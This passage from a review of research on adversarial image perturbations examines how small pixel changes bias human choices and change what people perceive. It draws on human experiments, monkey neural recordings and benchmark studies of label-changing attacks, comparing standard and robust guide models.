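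Veerabadran and colleagues also found no evidence that a few unusual images or especially conspicuous perturbations caused the effect. The bias was above chance for every target class or pair of classes in all three experiments, though it was larger for some classes than others.

### What a choice rate of 52% can show

Forced choice is sensitive because it yields a usable answer even when people feel they are guessing. A 52% choice rate could arise if everyone leaned very slightly towards the attacker's target on every trial. It could also arise if something in the picture led people to choose the target on 4% of trials and they guessed on the other 96%, since half of those guesses would match the target by chance. The average alone does not show which occurred, and either could occur without anyone seeing the target object in the picture.

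The sensitivity measure d′ puts the result on the same scale as a network's. For a choice between two pictures,

d′ = √2 · z(share of choices that match the target)

where z is the same conversion to standard deviations as in the detection studies. A share of 52% gives a d′ of 0.07. At the same budget, a network that had played no part in computing the attack made the matching choice 85.3% of the time, which gives a d′ of 1.48. These values describe sensitivity to which picture is more cat-like. They do not describe how well people or networks can tell that someone has altered a picture.

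The test procedure in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) lets people press a "Cannot tell" button instead of choosing, so that lucky guesses on unreadable images do not count as recognition. This suits a study of what people can identify, but it might remove the evidence in a study of faint influences, because people who would have pressed the button may still choose the target slightly more often than chance when they have to answer.

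To test for a category change, researchers have to let people name the original object. When Veerabadran and colleagues did this with single attacked images, participants made relatively few errors, even at a perturbation budget of 16. Their results are therefore evidence that perturbations can bias people's choices without changing the category they see. Perturbations made with robust guide models, however, can sometimes make people name a different object.

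### Influence without awareness

A change of 2 grey levels may have influenced people who could not see it. In a post about the research, *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too*, Elsayed and Mozer (2024) write that participants typically felt their choice was arbitrary, and point to other research in which people's choices reflected signals too weak for them to report.

A choice can feel arbitrary even to someone who sees that two pictures differ. A participant might notice extra grain in one omelette and still think that neither looks anything like a cat. To show that perturbations influence people without their awareness, an experimenter would have to test whether the same people can detect the perturbations in the same images, and find a bias where detection is at chance. The main text of the 2023 article reports no such test at a perturbation budget of 2.

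Detection rates from other studies can't fill the gap either. Participants in the bird survey in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* did poorly at 2/255, but they judged one picture at a time. Veerabadran and colleagues' participants saw two versions together. Each version could differ from the original by 2 grey levels in opposite directions, so the two versions could differ by as much as 4 levels in a pixel value. Sen and colleagues' participants noticed an attack on the macaw photograph at about 2 grey levels per value when they could switch back to the original. Some of Veerabadran and colleagues' participants may well have seen a difference, even at the smallest budget.

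### The dispute over agreement with machine labels

Psychologists have also argued about how often people agree with a network's strange answers, although the images in that dispute were either visibly altered or not photographs. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, recruited 1,800 people for eight experiments. In most of them, participants guessed which label a machine had given an image. Many of the images were "fooling images", synthetic patterns that a network confidently labels as familiar objects, such as an orange-yellow blob labeled "bagel".

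Zhou and Firestone mainly reported the percentage of people who agreed with the network more often than chance. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data and calculated how often people agreed on average. The two measures give very different impressions of the same experiments:

| Images | Options per trial | Participants above chance | Average agreement | Agreement expected from guessing |
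| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Synthetic patterns, network's label or a random one | 2 | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Synthetic patterns, network's first or second choice | 2 | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Synthetic patterns, all labels | 48 | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Patterns like television static | 8 | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered handwritten digits | 9 | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a small patch of noise | 2 | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
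| 3D objects with an altered surface | 2 | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

With 48 labels and 48 images, someone guessing would match the network once on average. Zhou and Firestone counted anyone with two or more matches as above chance, along with half of those who had exactly one. Dujmović and colleagues calculate that 45% of blindfolded participants would have passed this test. An 88% pass rate is well above that, so the agreement was real, but no participant matched the network on half or more of the images. The result was almost the same, at 10.0%, when Zhou and Firestone asked "What is this?" instead of asking people to think like a machine.

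Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were using simple cues such as colour to rule out unlikely labels. They took ten of the synthetic patterns and replaced the random alternatives with labels that shared a visible feature with the image. For a glowing orange curve that the network classified as "volcano", the alternatives were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". Average agreement with the network was 49.8% when the alternatives were random and 28.5% when they were matched, compared with 25% for guessing.

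They also made new static-like images to fool two networks, AlexNet and ResNet-18, and asked people to pick which of three images contained a given object. Overall, people agreed with the networks at chance level, and agreement was not significantly above chance for any single image. Using images on which at least nine out of ten networks agreed did not raise people's agreement either. With matched alternatives, people chose the networks' label slightly less often than chance.

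These tests show that the high agreement in some of Zhou and Firestone's experiments depended on easy alternatives and the choice of images. They do not establish a general level of agreement, because the experimenters chose the difficult labels by their own judgement and other labels would have produced a different percentage. The drop from 49.8% to 28.5% is good evidence that people were ruling out labels. A network given the same image, by contrast, was over 99% confident in one label out of 1,000.

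Zhou and Firestone partly anticipated this objection. They doubt that most participants truly recognised the objects, and they distinguish between looking like something and looking to be that thing. A cloud, for example, can look like a dog without anyone taking it for one. Classifiers and participants in a forced-choice task have to choose a label in either case, so agreement between them may reflect resemblance alone.

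None of this directly tests faint perturbations. Some of the altered digits had up to 14% of their pixels changed, and the noise patches, though small, were easily visible. Zhou and Firestone doubted that people could see a gibbon in the attacked panda, even in a forced choice, and suggested that limits of eyesight might be the reason. Veerabadran and colleagues' later results suggest that people are somewhat sensitive to changes of only 2 grey levels, though not necessarily to a change as small as the panda's.

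### Shape, edges and higher-order statistics

If the same perturbation influences both people and networks, they must respond to something in common. To find it, Veerabadran and colleagues compared attacks from two types of network. Convolutional networks apply small filters across the image and combine the local patterns they detect. Self-attention networks divide the image into patches and can relate any patch to any other from the start. The researchers trained both types on the same photographs, and they reached similar ImageNet accuracy (86.3% and 86.6%).

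In a version of Experiment 4, people made the choice favoured by the attack 51.5% of the time when it was computed from convolutional networks and 52.5% when it was computed from self-attention networks. Both figures were above chance, but the difference between them was not statistically significant. Experiment 5 compared the attacks directly. Its 396 participants saw two versions of a photograph, one computed from each type of network, both perturbed towards the same class with a budget of 16. Asked which version looked more like that class, they chose the self-attention version 60% to 63% of the time.

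Veerabadran and colleagues think shape may explain the preference. They tested both types of network on images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. The self-attention networks classified the images by shape in 46.9% of cases and the convolutional ones in 41.7%. Perturbations from the self-attention networks also contained more edges, and people tended to prefer the version whose perturbation had more edges. The correlation was only 0.16, so edges explain little of the variation in people's choices.

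The evidence for shape is suggestive at best. With only two types of network to compare, any other difference between them could be responsible, such as the self-attention networks' better performance on noisy images. Experiment 5 also lacked the reversed question that made Experiment 4 convincing. If people think a picture with stronger edges looks more like any object, they would prefer the self-attention version whatever the target class.

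The researchers' broader explanation is that people and networks are both sensitive to higher-order statistics of natural images. Low-order statistics include average brightness, contrast and the correlation between pairs of pixels. Higher-order statistics describe how larger groups of pixels vary together, such as those along a contour or in a patch of fur. A perturbation might give a photograph of an omelette a trace of the pixel relationships common in photographs of cats, even if it adds no recognizable ear or whisker.

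Two findings support this explanation. First, flipping or mirroring a perturbation preserves its size and pixel values but weakens its influence, so the influence depends on how the pattern fits the photograph. Second, networks with very different designs produce perturbations that influence people, so the cause is unlikely to be a special similarity between convolutional networks and the visual cortex. But Veerabadran and colleagues never varied a particular statistic to measure its effect, so they cannot say which statistics matter. Dujmović and colleagues attribute human agreement to "superficial features", such as a texture that suggests several animals, and these features might be examples of such statistics.

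### People's use of non-robust features

Dujmović and colleagues contrast networks' reliance on non-robust features with people's tendency to use shape, but they accept that Elsayed and colleagues' results seem to show some human sensitivity to non-robust features. Veerabadran and colleagues' results suggest the same sensitivity with much smaller perturbations. Many readers are less careful than Dujmović and colleagues, and take Ilyas and colleagues' account to mean that people do not use non-robust features at all.

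The evidence is indirect, because nobody identified which features the perturbations changed. The 2018 guide model used ten standard networks, and the 2023 article mentions no adversarial training for its six, so the attacks probably worked mainly through non-robust features. But both teams designed their attacks to transfer between networks, and Springer and colleagues found that slightly robust features transfer best. The 2023 attacks also had to survive rotation and resizing, which would tend to exclude the most fragile patterns. People might also have responded to faint traces of robust features, as in Engstrom and colleagues' cat-and-dog example.

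The results rule out the strongest form of the claim, that perturbations which fool standard networks at small budgets have no effect on human judgement. A safer claim is that people give the original object far more weight than networks do. Experiment 4 removed the original object's influence by showing it in both pictures, yet at a budget of 2, people's choices were 2 points above chance and the network's were 35 points above chance.

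These experiments are reassuring for a threat model in which the limit on the attacker is meant to keep the correct label valid, because people still named the original object in nearly all the images at budgets up to 16 grey levels. But even 2 grey levels may be too many if the limit is meant to guarantee that the images have no effect on people. Elsayed and colleagues also warn against defining an adversarial image as one that people and machines judge differently, since by that definition no attack could fool a person. They instead count an answer as wrong if it differs from the label that people gave the unaltered photograph.

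Both teams suggest that someone could alter a politician's photograph to make the person seem more or less trustworthy. Veerabadran and colleagues add that an effect too weak to matter for one viewer could be reliable across a population. If a million people had to choose between two versions of an omelette and 52% chose the same one, it would receive 40,000 more choices than the other. But neither team tested trustworthiness, and voters do not choose between two nearly identical photographs of the same candidate. When options differ in ways that people care about, those differences would probably outweigh a bias this small.

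## Perturbations from robust models that change what people see

Veerabadran and colleagues computed their attacks from standard networks, and people usually still named the original object even at an ℓ∞ budget of 16 grey levels. On a 224 × 224 image, that budget allows an ℓ2 norm of up to 24. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*, the published version of *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, used perturbations only slightly larger than this, with an ℓ2 norm of 30, but computed them from robust models. Most people then named a different animal. (ℓ2 norms in this section are on the 0–1 scale, for 224 × 224 images, unless stated otherwise.)

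### Four guide models and nine categories

The four guide models were ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet. One was a standard model, and the other three were adversarially trained with ℓ2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10. Spread evenly over an image, these budgets would change each pixel value by about 0.7, 2 and 7 grey levels.

The photographs came from Restricted ImageNet, whose nine classes are dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo attacked each photograph in two ways. The untargeted attack pushed the guide model away from the correct label, and the targeted attack pushed it towards a chosen label from the other eight. Both attacks used projected gradient descent with budgets from 0.1 to 50, and the number of steps rose with the budget from 200 to 2,000.

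The 119 participants, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, saw one image at a time for 200 milliseconds, followed by a blank grey screen rather than the burst of random patterns used in Elsayed and colleagues' experiment. They chose among nine labelled buttons, without a time limit. The original category was always one of the nine options, so the experiment could measure category change as well as choice bias.

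People sometimes look away or press a button at random. To correct for this, each session included ten pictures of a blue circle or triangle, which an attentive person should always get right. If a participant presses at random on a share γ of trials, the corrected probability of an answer is

p = (p̂ − γ/9) / (1 − γ)

where p̂ is the observed probability. Someone who missed one of the ten shapes would have an estimated γ of 11.25%, slightly more than 10% because one random press in nine is right by luck. An observed rate of 60% would then become 66%. Ten trials give only a coarse estimate for each person, but the correction has little effect on the averages. The median γ was zero and the mean was 4.9%, at which an observed 57.6% would become 60%.

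### What people reported

The guide model made an enormous difference to people's answers.

| Source of the change | Untargeted attack | Targeted attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard model | Weak effect on people at low budgets | No targeted effect |
| Robust model, trained at ℓ2 1 | Less effect than the model trained at ℓ2 3 | Less efficient than blending two photographs |
| Robust model, trained at ℓ2 3 | About 90% of reports left the original category at ℓ2 30 | 60% of reports named the target at ℓ2 30 |
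| Robust model, trained at ℓ2 10 | Less effect for a given budget than the model trained at ℓ2 3 | Reliable, slightly less efficient than the model trained at ℓ2 3 |
| Random noise | 13.4% errors at ℓ2 30, against 11.6% on clean images | Not applicable |
| Blending in a photograph of the target class | Not applicable | Close to baseline up to ℓ2 30 |

Someone who recognised nothing and guessed among the nine buttons would also choose a category other than the original 89% of the time. The 90% figure for untargeted perturbations therefore shows that people stopped seeing the original animal, but they may not have seen another one in its place.

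The targeted result does show this. Guessing would produce the target about 11% of the time. People who could still see the original animal would choose the target much less often, since the 11.6% error rate on clean photographs, spread over eight wrong categories, averages about 1.5% for each. Even if people guessed whenever they failed to see the target, they would have to recognise it on about 55% of trials to choose it 60% of the time. On some of those trials, they may have chosen the target because the image merely resembled it, as a cloud can look like a dog, since they had no button for "none of these".

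Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo repeated the targeted test at ℓ2 30 with other starting images. The rate was 51% for new photographs of the same nine animals, 55% for arbitrary photographs from the internet and social media, and 70% for pure noise. The noise result is weaker evidence of category change because noise contains no original object to compete with the target. They also concede that some of the images made from noise were unconvincing.

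The method also worked for nine animals outside the original set, including lions, owls and zebras, though less strongly on average. To target a new animal, the attack moved the image's features in the guide model towards the average features of 60 photographs of that animal. In another test, the attack targeted two categories at once, such as frog and bird, and people's answers tended to split between the two.

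According to the supplement to *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*, untargeted attacks with an ℓ2 budget of 20 disrupted people's answers about as much at viewing times of up to 800 milliseconds as at 200, so short exposure does not explain the effect. Shorter exposures, down to 17 milliseconds, increased the disruption modestly or not at all.

People were still harder to fool than the robust model. The comparison used a second network with the same design and training but a different random starting point, because this network, like the people, had not supplied the gradients. Perturbations typically had to be about twice as large to disrupt people as often as they disrupted the second network. The gap was much wider for the standard model, where perturbations far too small to affect people misled a second standard network.

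### Why the guide model matters

With a standard guide model, a larger budget mostly lets the attacker add more of the weak patterns that people barely use, so the image still doesn't look like a frog. With a robust guide model, the attacker has to alter the features that model still uses, which seem to include outlines, markings and other patterns that people also use. A perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 30 can therefore make a picture of a dog look either noisy or like a frog, depending on the guide model.

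This explanation fits the poor results from the model trained at ℓ2 1, which may have kept too many weak patterns. It is less clear why training at ℓ2 10 was slightly worse than at ℓ2 3. Perhaps the stronger training also discarded some finer detail that helps people recognise an animal. Perturbations from models trained against ℓ∞ attacks changed people's answers significantly less than those from models trained against ℓ2 attacks.

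Comparing guide models at equal budgets is complicated because an attack may use only part of its budget. Once the guide model assigns the target a probability near 1, continuing a targeted attack has little further effect, and a standard model reaches that point with a very small change. The standard model's targeted perturbations may therefore have been smaller than the robust model's at the same nominal budget. This is less of a problem for untargeted attacks, whose loss can keep rising after the label has changed, and they showed the same contrast between guide models.

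Recordings from monkeys independently support the role of the guide model. In *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025) fitted a standard and a robust ResNet-50 to the responses of face-sensitive sites in inferior temporal (IT) cortex. For many sites, the two fitted models predicted responses to ordinary photographs almost equally well. They then used each model to alter ten photographs in 11 graded steps, meant to move a site's firing from low to high, and showed the altered images to the monkey the next day.

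The correlation between intended and actual firing averaged 0.855 for the robust model's images and 0.470 for the standard model's. In a second monkey, the figures were 0.711 and 0.308. Prince and colleagues observed that the robust model emphasised the contours of faces and the standard one altered textures such as hair and fur. They also made images for which one model predicted strong firing and the other weak firing. Only the robust model's predictions correlated positively with the recordings.

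This was a small case study, with two networks and five sites per monkey. A later abstract from the same project, Wang (2025), *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium*, reports recordings from five macaques and image changes designed with ten networks. Changes designed with adversarially trained versions of ResNet and a vision transformer consistently moved the neurons' firing as intended. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, cite a 2026 paper by Prince and colleagues for the same advantage of robust models. They also warn that perturbations can transfer from a model to people when the two agree only partly, so successful transfer does not establish that the model and people categorize images in the same way.

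A model can predict neurons well and still be bad at controlling them. Wang, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control*, explain this with a linear model, which predicts a response as wᵀx, a weighted sum of image features x. Prediction tests the weights w only on the combinations of features found in natural images, but control changes the image's features in the direction of w, including any parts of w that the natural images barely tested.

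Suppose a neuron responds to one broad pattern, whose strength has a standard deviation of 1 across photographs. The photographs also contain 99 fine patterns, independent of one another, each with a standard deviation of only 0.01 and no effect on the neuron. A fitted model that wrongly gives all 100 patterns a weight of 1 will still predict well, because the 99 wrong weights add an error with a standard deviation of only about 0.1. But if an experimenter changes an image by a total length of 1 in the direction of the model's weights, each pattern changes by 0.1. The predicted response rises by 10, while the actual response rises by 0.1. Changing only the broad pattern by the same total length would have raised the actual response by 1.

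Fine detail varies less across natural images than broad patterns do, so errors of this kind tend to be concentrated at high spatial frequencies. Wang and colleagues report that models that fail at control tend to produce high-frequency changes. Adversarial training would discourage the mistaken weights, since an attacker could exploit each one. The theory concerns models fitted to neurons, so applying it to how people categorize images is an analogy. It does explain how a standard model can label photographs accurately but poorly predict which image changes would alter a person's choice.

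McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025), in *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard*, fitted 14 networks and robust versions of ResNet-50 to brain scans of four people who had looked at photographs. Standard and robust models were about equally good at predicting activity in brain areas that respond to faces, bodies and places. A perturbation that strongly changed one standard model's prediction had little effect on the other models, but perturbations from robust models transferred better.

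McNeal and Ratan Murty then let each perturbation grow until it had a fixed effect on the model it came from. Perturbations from robust models made pictures look more or less like faces when they targeted the face area, and turned people into background when they targeted the place area. Those from standard models left the pictures looking unchanged. Part of this contrast must come from size, since standard models needed much smaller changes to reach the same effect. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo's comparison is fairer because it set the same limit on perturbation size for both kinds of model. McNeal and Ratan Murty recorded no new brain activity, so the effect of their altered faces on the face area is a prediction that no one has yet tested in a scanner.

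### How small is an ℓ2 norm of 30?

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo call perturbations up to an ℓ2 norm of 30 "low-norm" because random noise of that size hardly affects people's ability to name the animal. They also compare it with the distance between two photographs, which is typically about 130, so a norm of 30 is 23% of the way from one to the other. In their blending test, they moved images part of the way toward a picture of the target animal, and people still saw the original.

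Both comparisons are reasonable, but neither shows whether people would notice the change, because participants were asked which animal they saw, not whether the image had been altered. A perturbation of ℓ2 30 amounts to about 20 grey levels per value, about ten times the just noticeable difference of about 2 grey levels that Sen and colleagues found for projected gradient descent on the macaw photograph.

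This ratio combines numbers from two unlike studies. The threshold was measured with one photograph and one standard guide model, on people who could go back to the original. In the other experiment, people saw a single version for a fifth of a second. Perturbations from a robust model also have a different pattern, and nobody has measured the threshold for it. For Sen and colleagues' one-step attack on the panda, the threshold was 4 grey levels, which would make the ratio 5 instead of 10. Still, the ratio would have to be too high by a large factor for a change of ℓ2 30 to be invisible to people comparing the two pictures.

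The change is probably even larger in the parts of the picture that matter. If an attack changed only a quarter of the picture, such as the animal's head and the area around it, an ℓ2 budget of 30 would allow a root-mean-square change of about 40 grey levels there.

A viewer without the original might still not suspect tampering. Static on a photograph of a dog gives people a reason to suspect it, but a plausible frog may not, even though the pixels have changed just as much. People could therefore detect a perturbation less often when it changes the category they see than when it is noise of equal norm.

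People's accuracy under random noise is a poor basis for deciding the budget within which a threat model treats the correct label as safe. People made 13.4% errors with noise at ℓ2 30, but the untargeted attack at the same budget changed about 90% of reports. An attacker doesn't choose directions at random, and the average effect of random directions is weak evidence about the effect of the worst one. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo describe even their own figures as lower bounds, since a better model of human vision could find smaller changes with the same effect.

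### What happens near ℓ2 3

If people can overlook a change to robust features, they most likely do so at much smaller budgets. Rescaled to a 224 × 224 image, the macaw threshold of 2 grey levels corresponds to an ℓ2 norm of about 3.1, almost exactly the training budget of the most effective guide model.

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo tested people at budgets in this range, but they report the results as curves and give exact rates only for ℓ2 30. People needed about twice the perturbation that the second robust network did, so as a rough estimate, their answers should change about as often at ℓ2 3 as the network's do at ℓ2 1.5. The network was trained to resist attacks twice as large as ℓ2 1.5, so few of its answers should change, and few of people's at ℓ2 3. However, the twofold ratio summarises the whole curve and may not hold at its lower end.

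They also looked for the smallest budget at which more than 10% of people's reports named the attacker's target. The scores were 9 for the guide model trained at ℓ2 3, 11 for the one trained at ℓ2 10, 47 for blending and 196 for the guide model trained at ℓ2 1. The standard model never reached 10%. These scores are harder to interpret because the paper describes a search over 100 points between ℓ2 0 and 30, and 47 is too large to be a budget in that range, while 196 is too large to be a position among the 100 points.

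The difference matters for the best guide model. If its score of 9 is an ℓ2 norm, targeted perturbations with an ℓ2 norm of 3 moved at most 10% of reports to the target. If 9 is a position on the scale, it corresponds to an ℓ2 norm of about 2.7, which is close to the macaw threshold, and at that size people were already naming the target several times as often as they would on clean images. The first reading fits the estimate from the rule of two better. The experimenters have released their code and data, which should make it possible to settle the question without a new experiment.

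The definition of a robust feature gives another reason to expect little category change at ℓ2 3. An attacker must exceed ℓ2 3 to reverse the features that are robust within it, and the main experiment used perturbations ten times that size. If people rely on much the same features, then ℓ2 3 should rarely change the animal they see. It could still weaken those features or add a faint trace of others, which might bias a forced choice. Veerabadran and colleagues found such a bias at 2 grey levels with standard guide models. A natural next step would be the corresponding test with a robust guide model.

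There is equally little evidence on whether people can detect changes of this size. McNeal and Ratan Murty chose an ℓ2 budget of 5 for most of their analyses because a pilot experiment had placed it below the threshold for detecting noise. On a 224 × 224 image, that would be about 3 grey levels per value, somewhat above the macaw threshold. They give few details of the pilot, and a threshold for noise may not apply to the smoother changes that a robust model makes. At that budget, perturbations from their robust brain models were too weak to significantly change even those models' own predictions, so in these models, changes to robust features had little effect when they were small enough to go unnoticed.

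Neurons appear to be more sensitive than people's choice of category. Guo and colleagues used a robust model to change the responses of sites in a monkey's IT cortex with perturbations that had an ℓ2 norm of 1. They write that they and others in the field had thought IT neurons were unlikely to be sensitive to such small changes. An early version of their paper has the running title *Adversarially-trained artificial neurons are more robust than biological neurons* (2022). For whole categories, however, people were more robust than a robust network, needing about twice the perturbation. One possible reason for the difference is that recognising an animal depends on many neurons together, so a change aimed at one may have little effect on what people see.

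Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) extended this approach in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*. On the first day of each experiment, they recorded how about ten IT sites in a macaque responded to more than 10,000 photographs. Overnight, they fitted a robust ResNet-50, trained with ℓ2 perturbations of size up to 2, to those responses. They used the fitted model to perturb new photographs, aiming to raise activity at chosen sites without changing it at the others, and showed the monkey the results the next day.

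In one experiment with 50 photographs, the activity of three targeted sites rose by an average of 5.4, 3.8 and 3.5 standard deviations of their normal responses. The first site fired between 54 and 294 times a second for the unaltered photographs and an average of 514 times a second for the perturbed ones. When the experimenters targeted combinations of sites in three animals, the typical shift in the intended direction was 2.7 standard deviations, about two and a half times the unintended shift. They had to compute a separate perturbation for each photograph, because the model predicted that adding the same pattern to every picture would have no net effect. Similarly, the flipped and mirrored perturbations lost much of their influence on people.

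Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues describe the perturbations as "nearly imperceptible to the naked eye". If that is right, a robust model can find changes that people barely see but that drive late visual neurons beyond their normal range. However, the researchers based this description on their own inspection of the images, not on a detection test. Their attack objective limits side effects on other sites but not the size of the pixel change, so the paper gives no ℓ2 budget to compare with a just noticeable difference.

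The experiment also did not measure what the monkeys saw. The researchers suggest that many different states of IT cortex may correspond to much the same percept, so an attack could change neural activity substantially without changing the apparent object. These perturbations may therefore be invisible partly because they don't affect the combinations of neurons that identify an animal. If so, they would be unlikely to change the robust features people use for recognition without being noticed, even though they were designed using a robust model.

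## Attacks within the permitted budget that change the correct label

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo used perturbations ten times the size of their best guide model's training budget to make people name a different animal. Robustness benchmarks use much smaller budgets and are scored on the assumption that no change within the budget alters an image's correct label. Where that assumption fails, a benchmark can count a sensible answer as an error or miss an error.

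Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, looked for the missed errors. In an invariance attack, the model repeats its old answer although people would now give a different one. Let O(x) be the label people give an image x, and f(x) the label the model gives it. If the model was right about x, an altered image x′ is an invariance attack when

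‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, f(x′) = f(x) and O(x′) ≠ O(x)

People must also be able to identify what x′ shows, so smearing a digit until it is unreadable does not count. Without the budget, the definition would be trivial to satisfy, because any real 8 that the model misclassifies as a 3 would count as an attack on every 3 in the dataset.

### Turning one digit into another

Tramèr and colleagues used MNIST because it was the only image collection on which models could withstand large perturbations. Their attack program uses no gradients and therefore no guide model. To alter an 8, it collects training digits with other labels, then rotates them by up to 20 degrees and shifts, shears and resizes them. It picks the version that differs from the 8 in the fewest pixels, which might be a 3. Some of the differences are irrelevant, such as a slightly longer tail, so the program groups the differing pixels into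 clusters and tries each combination of clusters. A generative network then scores how convincing each result is as a 3. This process halves the number of changed pixels on average. The successful attacks changed a median of 25 of the 784 pixels. This count is the ℓ0 norm, which ignores how much each pixel changes.

A second version of the attack moves every pixel towards the aligned target digit, within an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 or 0.4 on the 0–1 scale (about 77 or 102 grey levels). At 0.4, a black pixel can rise to 0.4 and a white one can fall to 0.6, so new strokes are faint and old ones remain visible. At 0.5, an attacker could turn every digit into the same grey square. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand, using an image editor that enforced the limit.

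Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of which were unaltered. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label. The last three columns of the table cover only images whose label changed for people. Binary-ABS is another classifier designed to be robust.

| Automated attack | Label changed for people | Standard model gave the new label | Model trained at ℓ∞ 0.3 gave it | Binary-ABS gave it |
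| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ℓ0 | 55% | 80% | 56% | 47% |
| ℓ∞ 0.3 | 21% | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| ℓ∞ 0.4 | 37% | 51% | 16% | 8% |

The published human results for the ℓ0 attack contain an error, because the counts of 55 changed labels, 34 unchanged and 18 without a consensus add up to 107, but there were only 100 images. The ℓ∞ 0.3 row is based on only about 20 images, so the difference between 33% and 0% is about seven images.

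The hand-made digits changed people's labels in 26% of cases at a budget of 0.3 and 88% at 0.4. Many of the automated program's failures at 0.4 are therefore due to its own limits, and a better program could presumably change far more labels within the same budget.

Tramèr and colleagues also tested a certified model, whose designers had proved that it would give at least 87% of test digits their original label under any perturbation up to ℓ∞ 0.4. On the 100 automated images at that budget, the model gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people on only 63% of the images. On the hand-made images, it agreed with people on 12%. A program that always repeated the original label would get almost the same scores, since people's labels changed for 37% of the first set and 88% of the second. The proof is correct, but it guarantees the original label even on images that people now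 label differently.

### Why too large a budget makes a model ignore real differences

Suppose the smallest change that turns a particular 3 into a 5 has an ℓ∞ norm of 0.3, and a harmless change, such as greying the background, has a norm of 0.35. A model that is robust only up to 0.2 may still misclassify the 3 after the harmless change. A model that is robust up to 0.4 avoids this error but must also classify the 5 as a 3. No single budget prevents both errors, because the change that alters the correct label has a smaller norm than the harmless one.

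Experiments with a series of adversarially trained models fit this argument. As the training budget rose from 0 to 0.4, the models agreed less and less often with people's new labels. Even models trained with budgets below 0.1 did worse than a standard model on invariance attacks. A model trained at 0.2 had only 6% accuracy against ordinary attacks at 0.3, yet it was more vulnerable than a standard model to invariance attacks of that size.

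A model can become this unresponsive without losing accuracy on ordinary test images, because some robust, predictive features have little to do with what people look at. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of the number of pixels brighter than 0.5, which helps to identify an 8 in MNIST. Even a very large change of 0.4 per pixel cannot alter this count in a pure black-and-white digit, because white pixels stay at 0.6 or above and black ones at 0.4 or below. The count is therefore a robust feature by Ilyas and colleagues' definition, but nobody recognises an 8 by counting bright pixels.

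Training on slightly rotated and shifted digits made the models agree with people more often, though models trained with large perturbation budgets still did worse than a standard model. Another remedy is to train on the invariance attacks. This requires deciding on their labels, because the automated attacks changed people's answers only 21% to 55% of the time. *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) had ten people label 500 generated digits and used the most common answer for each.

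Replacing the norm with a better measure of distance would help only if the measure agreed with the labels. Tramèr and colleagues prove that a perfectly aligned measure, under which every image is closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class, is as hard to build as a perfect classifier. With such a measure, one could label any image by storing one example per class and choosing the nearest. But an attack limit needs only a region around each image in which the label stays the same, so the proof does not rule out a useful perceptual distance.

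The same problem can arise in photographs that contain small objects. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, a change with an ℓ2 norm of 19 (presumably on the 0–1 scale). Random noise of equal norm left the bird intact. They also cite work in which ℓ∞ changes of 25/255 reliably fooled people labelling CIFAR-10 photographs.

### Label changes at the usual CIFAR-10 budget

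The usual benchmark limit for CIFAR-10 is only a third of that, an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tested whether attacks within this limit change the correct label. They trained a robust model that correctly classified 73.71% of the 10,000 test images under AutoAttack, a record at the time. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 then each labelled the attacked versions of the 2,629 images the model got wrong, and rated their confidence in each label as high or low.

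The researchers called an image valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one did so with high confidence. By that rule, 727 images were invalid, which is 28% of those the model got wrong and 7% of the whole test set. For 39% of the invalid images, about 280, most raters chose the same wrong label as the model. These images seem to have changed category. The other invalid images showed no clear object.

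Some of the 727 may have been hard to recognise even before the attack. The model had misclassified about 630 test images without any attack, so the 2,629 probably included a disproportionate number of unclear photographs. But the three raters also labelled the clean versions, and their accuracy on the attacked ones was 25% lower on average, so the perturbations must have caused much of the difficulty. The main weakness is that there were only three raters, all from the team. The finding extends Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo's result to a budget that benchmarks use.

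Bartoldson and colleagues also extrapolated from hundreds of training runs that accuracy under attack would level off near 90%, however much data and computing power a developer used. If people correctly labelled every image that the model got right, they would average 90.46% on the attacked test set. The match is suggestive, but it depends on that assumption and on the judgements of three people.

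### A house, a sea and a disputed defence

Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, describes a much less formal test at the same budget. During a lecture at EPFL in Switzerland in November 2024, the audience saw two attacked images and a short list of possible answers. They overwhelmingly made the same mistakes as the attacked model, classifying a picture of a house as a road and a picture of the sea as a mountain.

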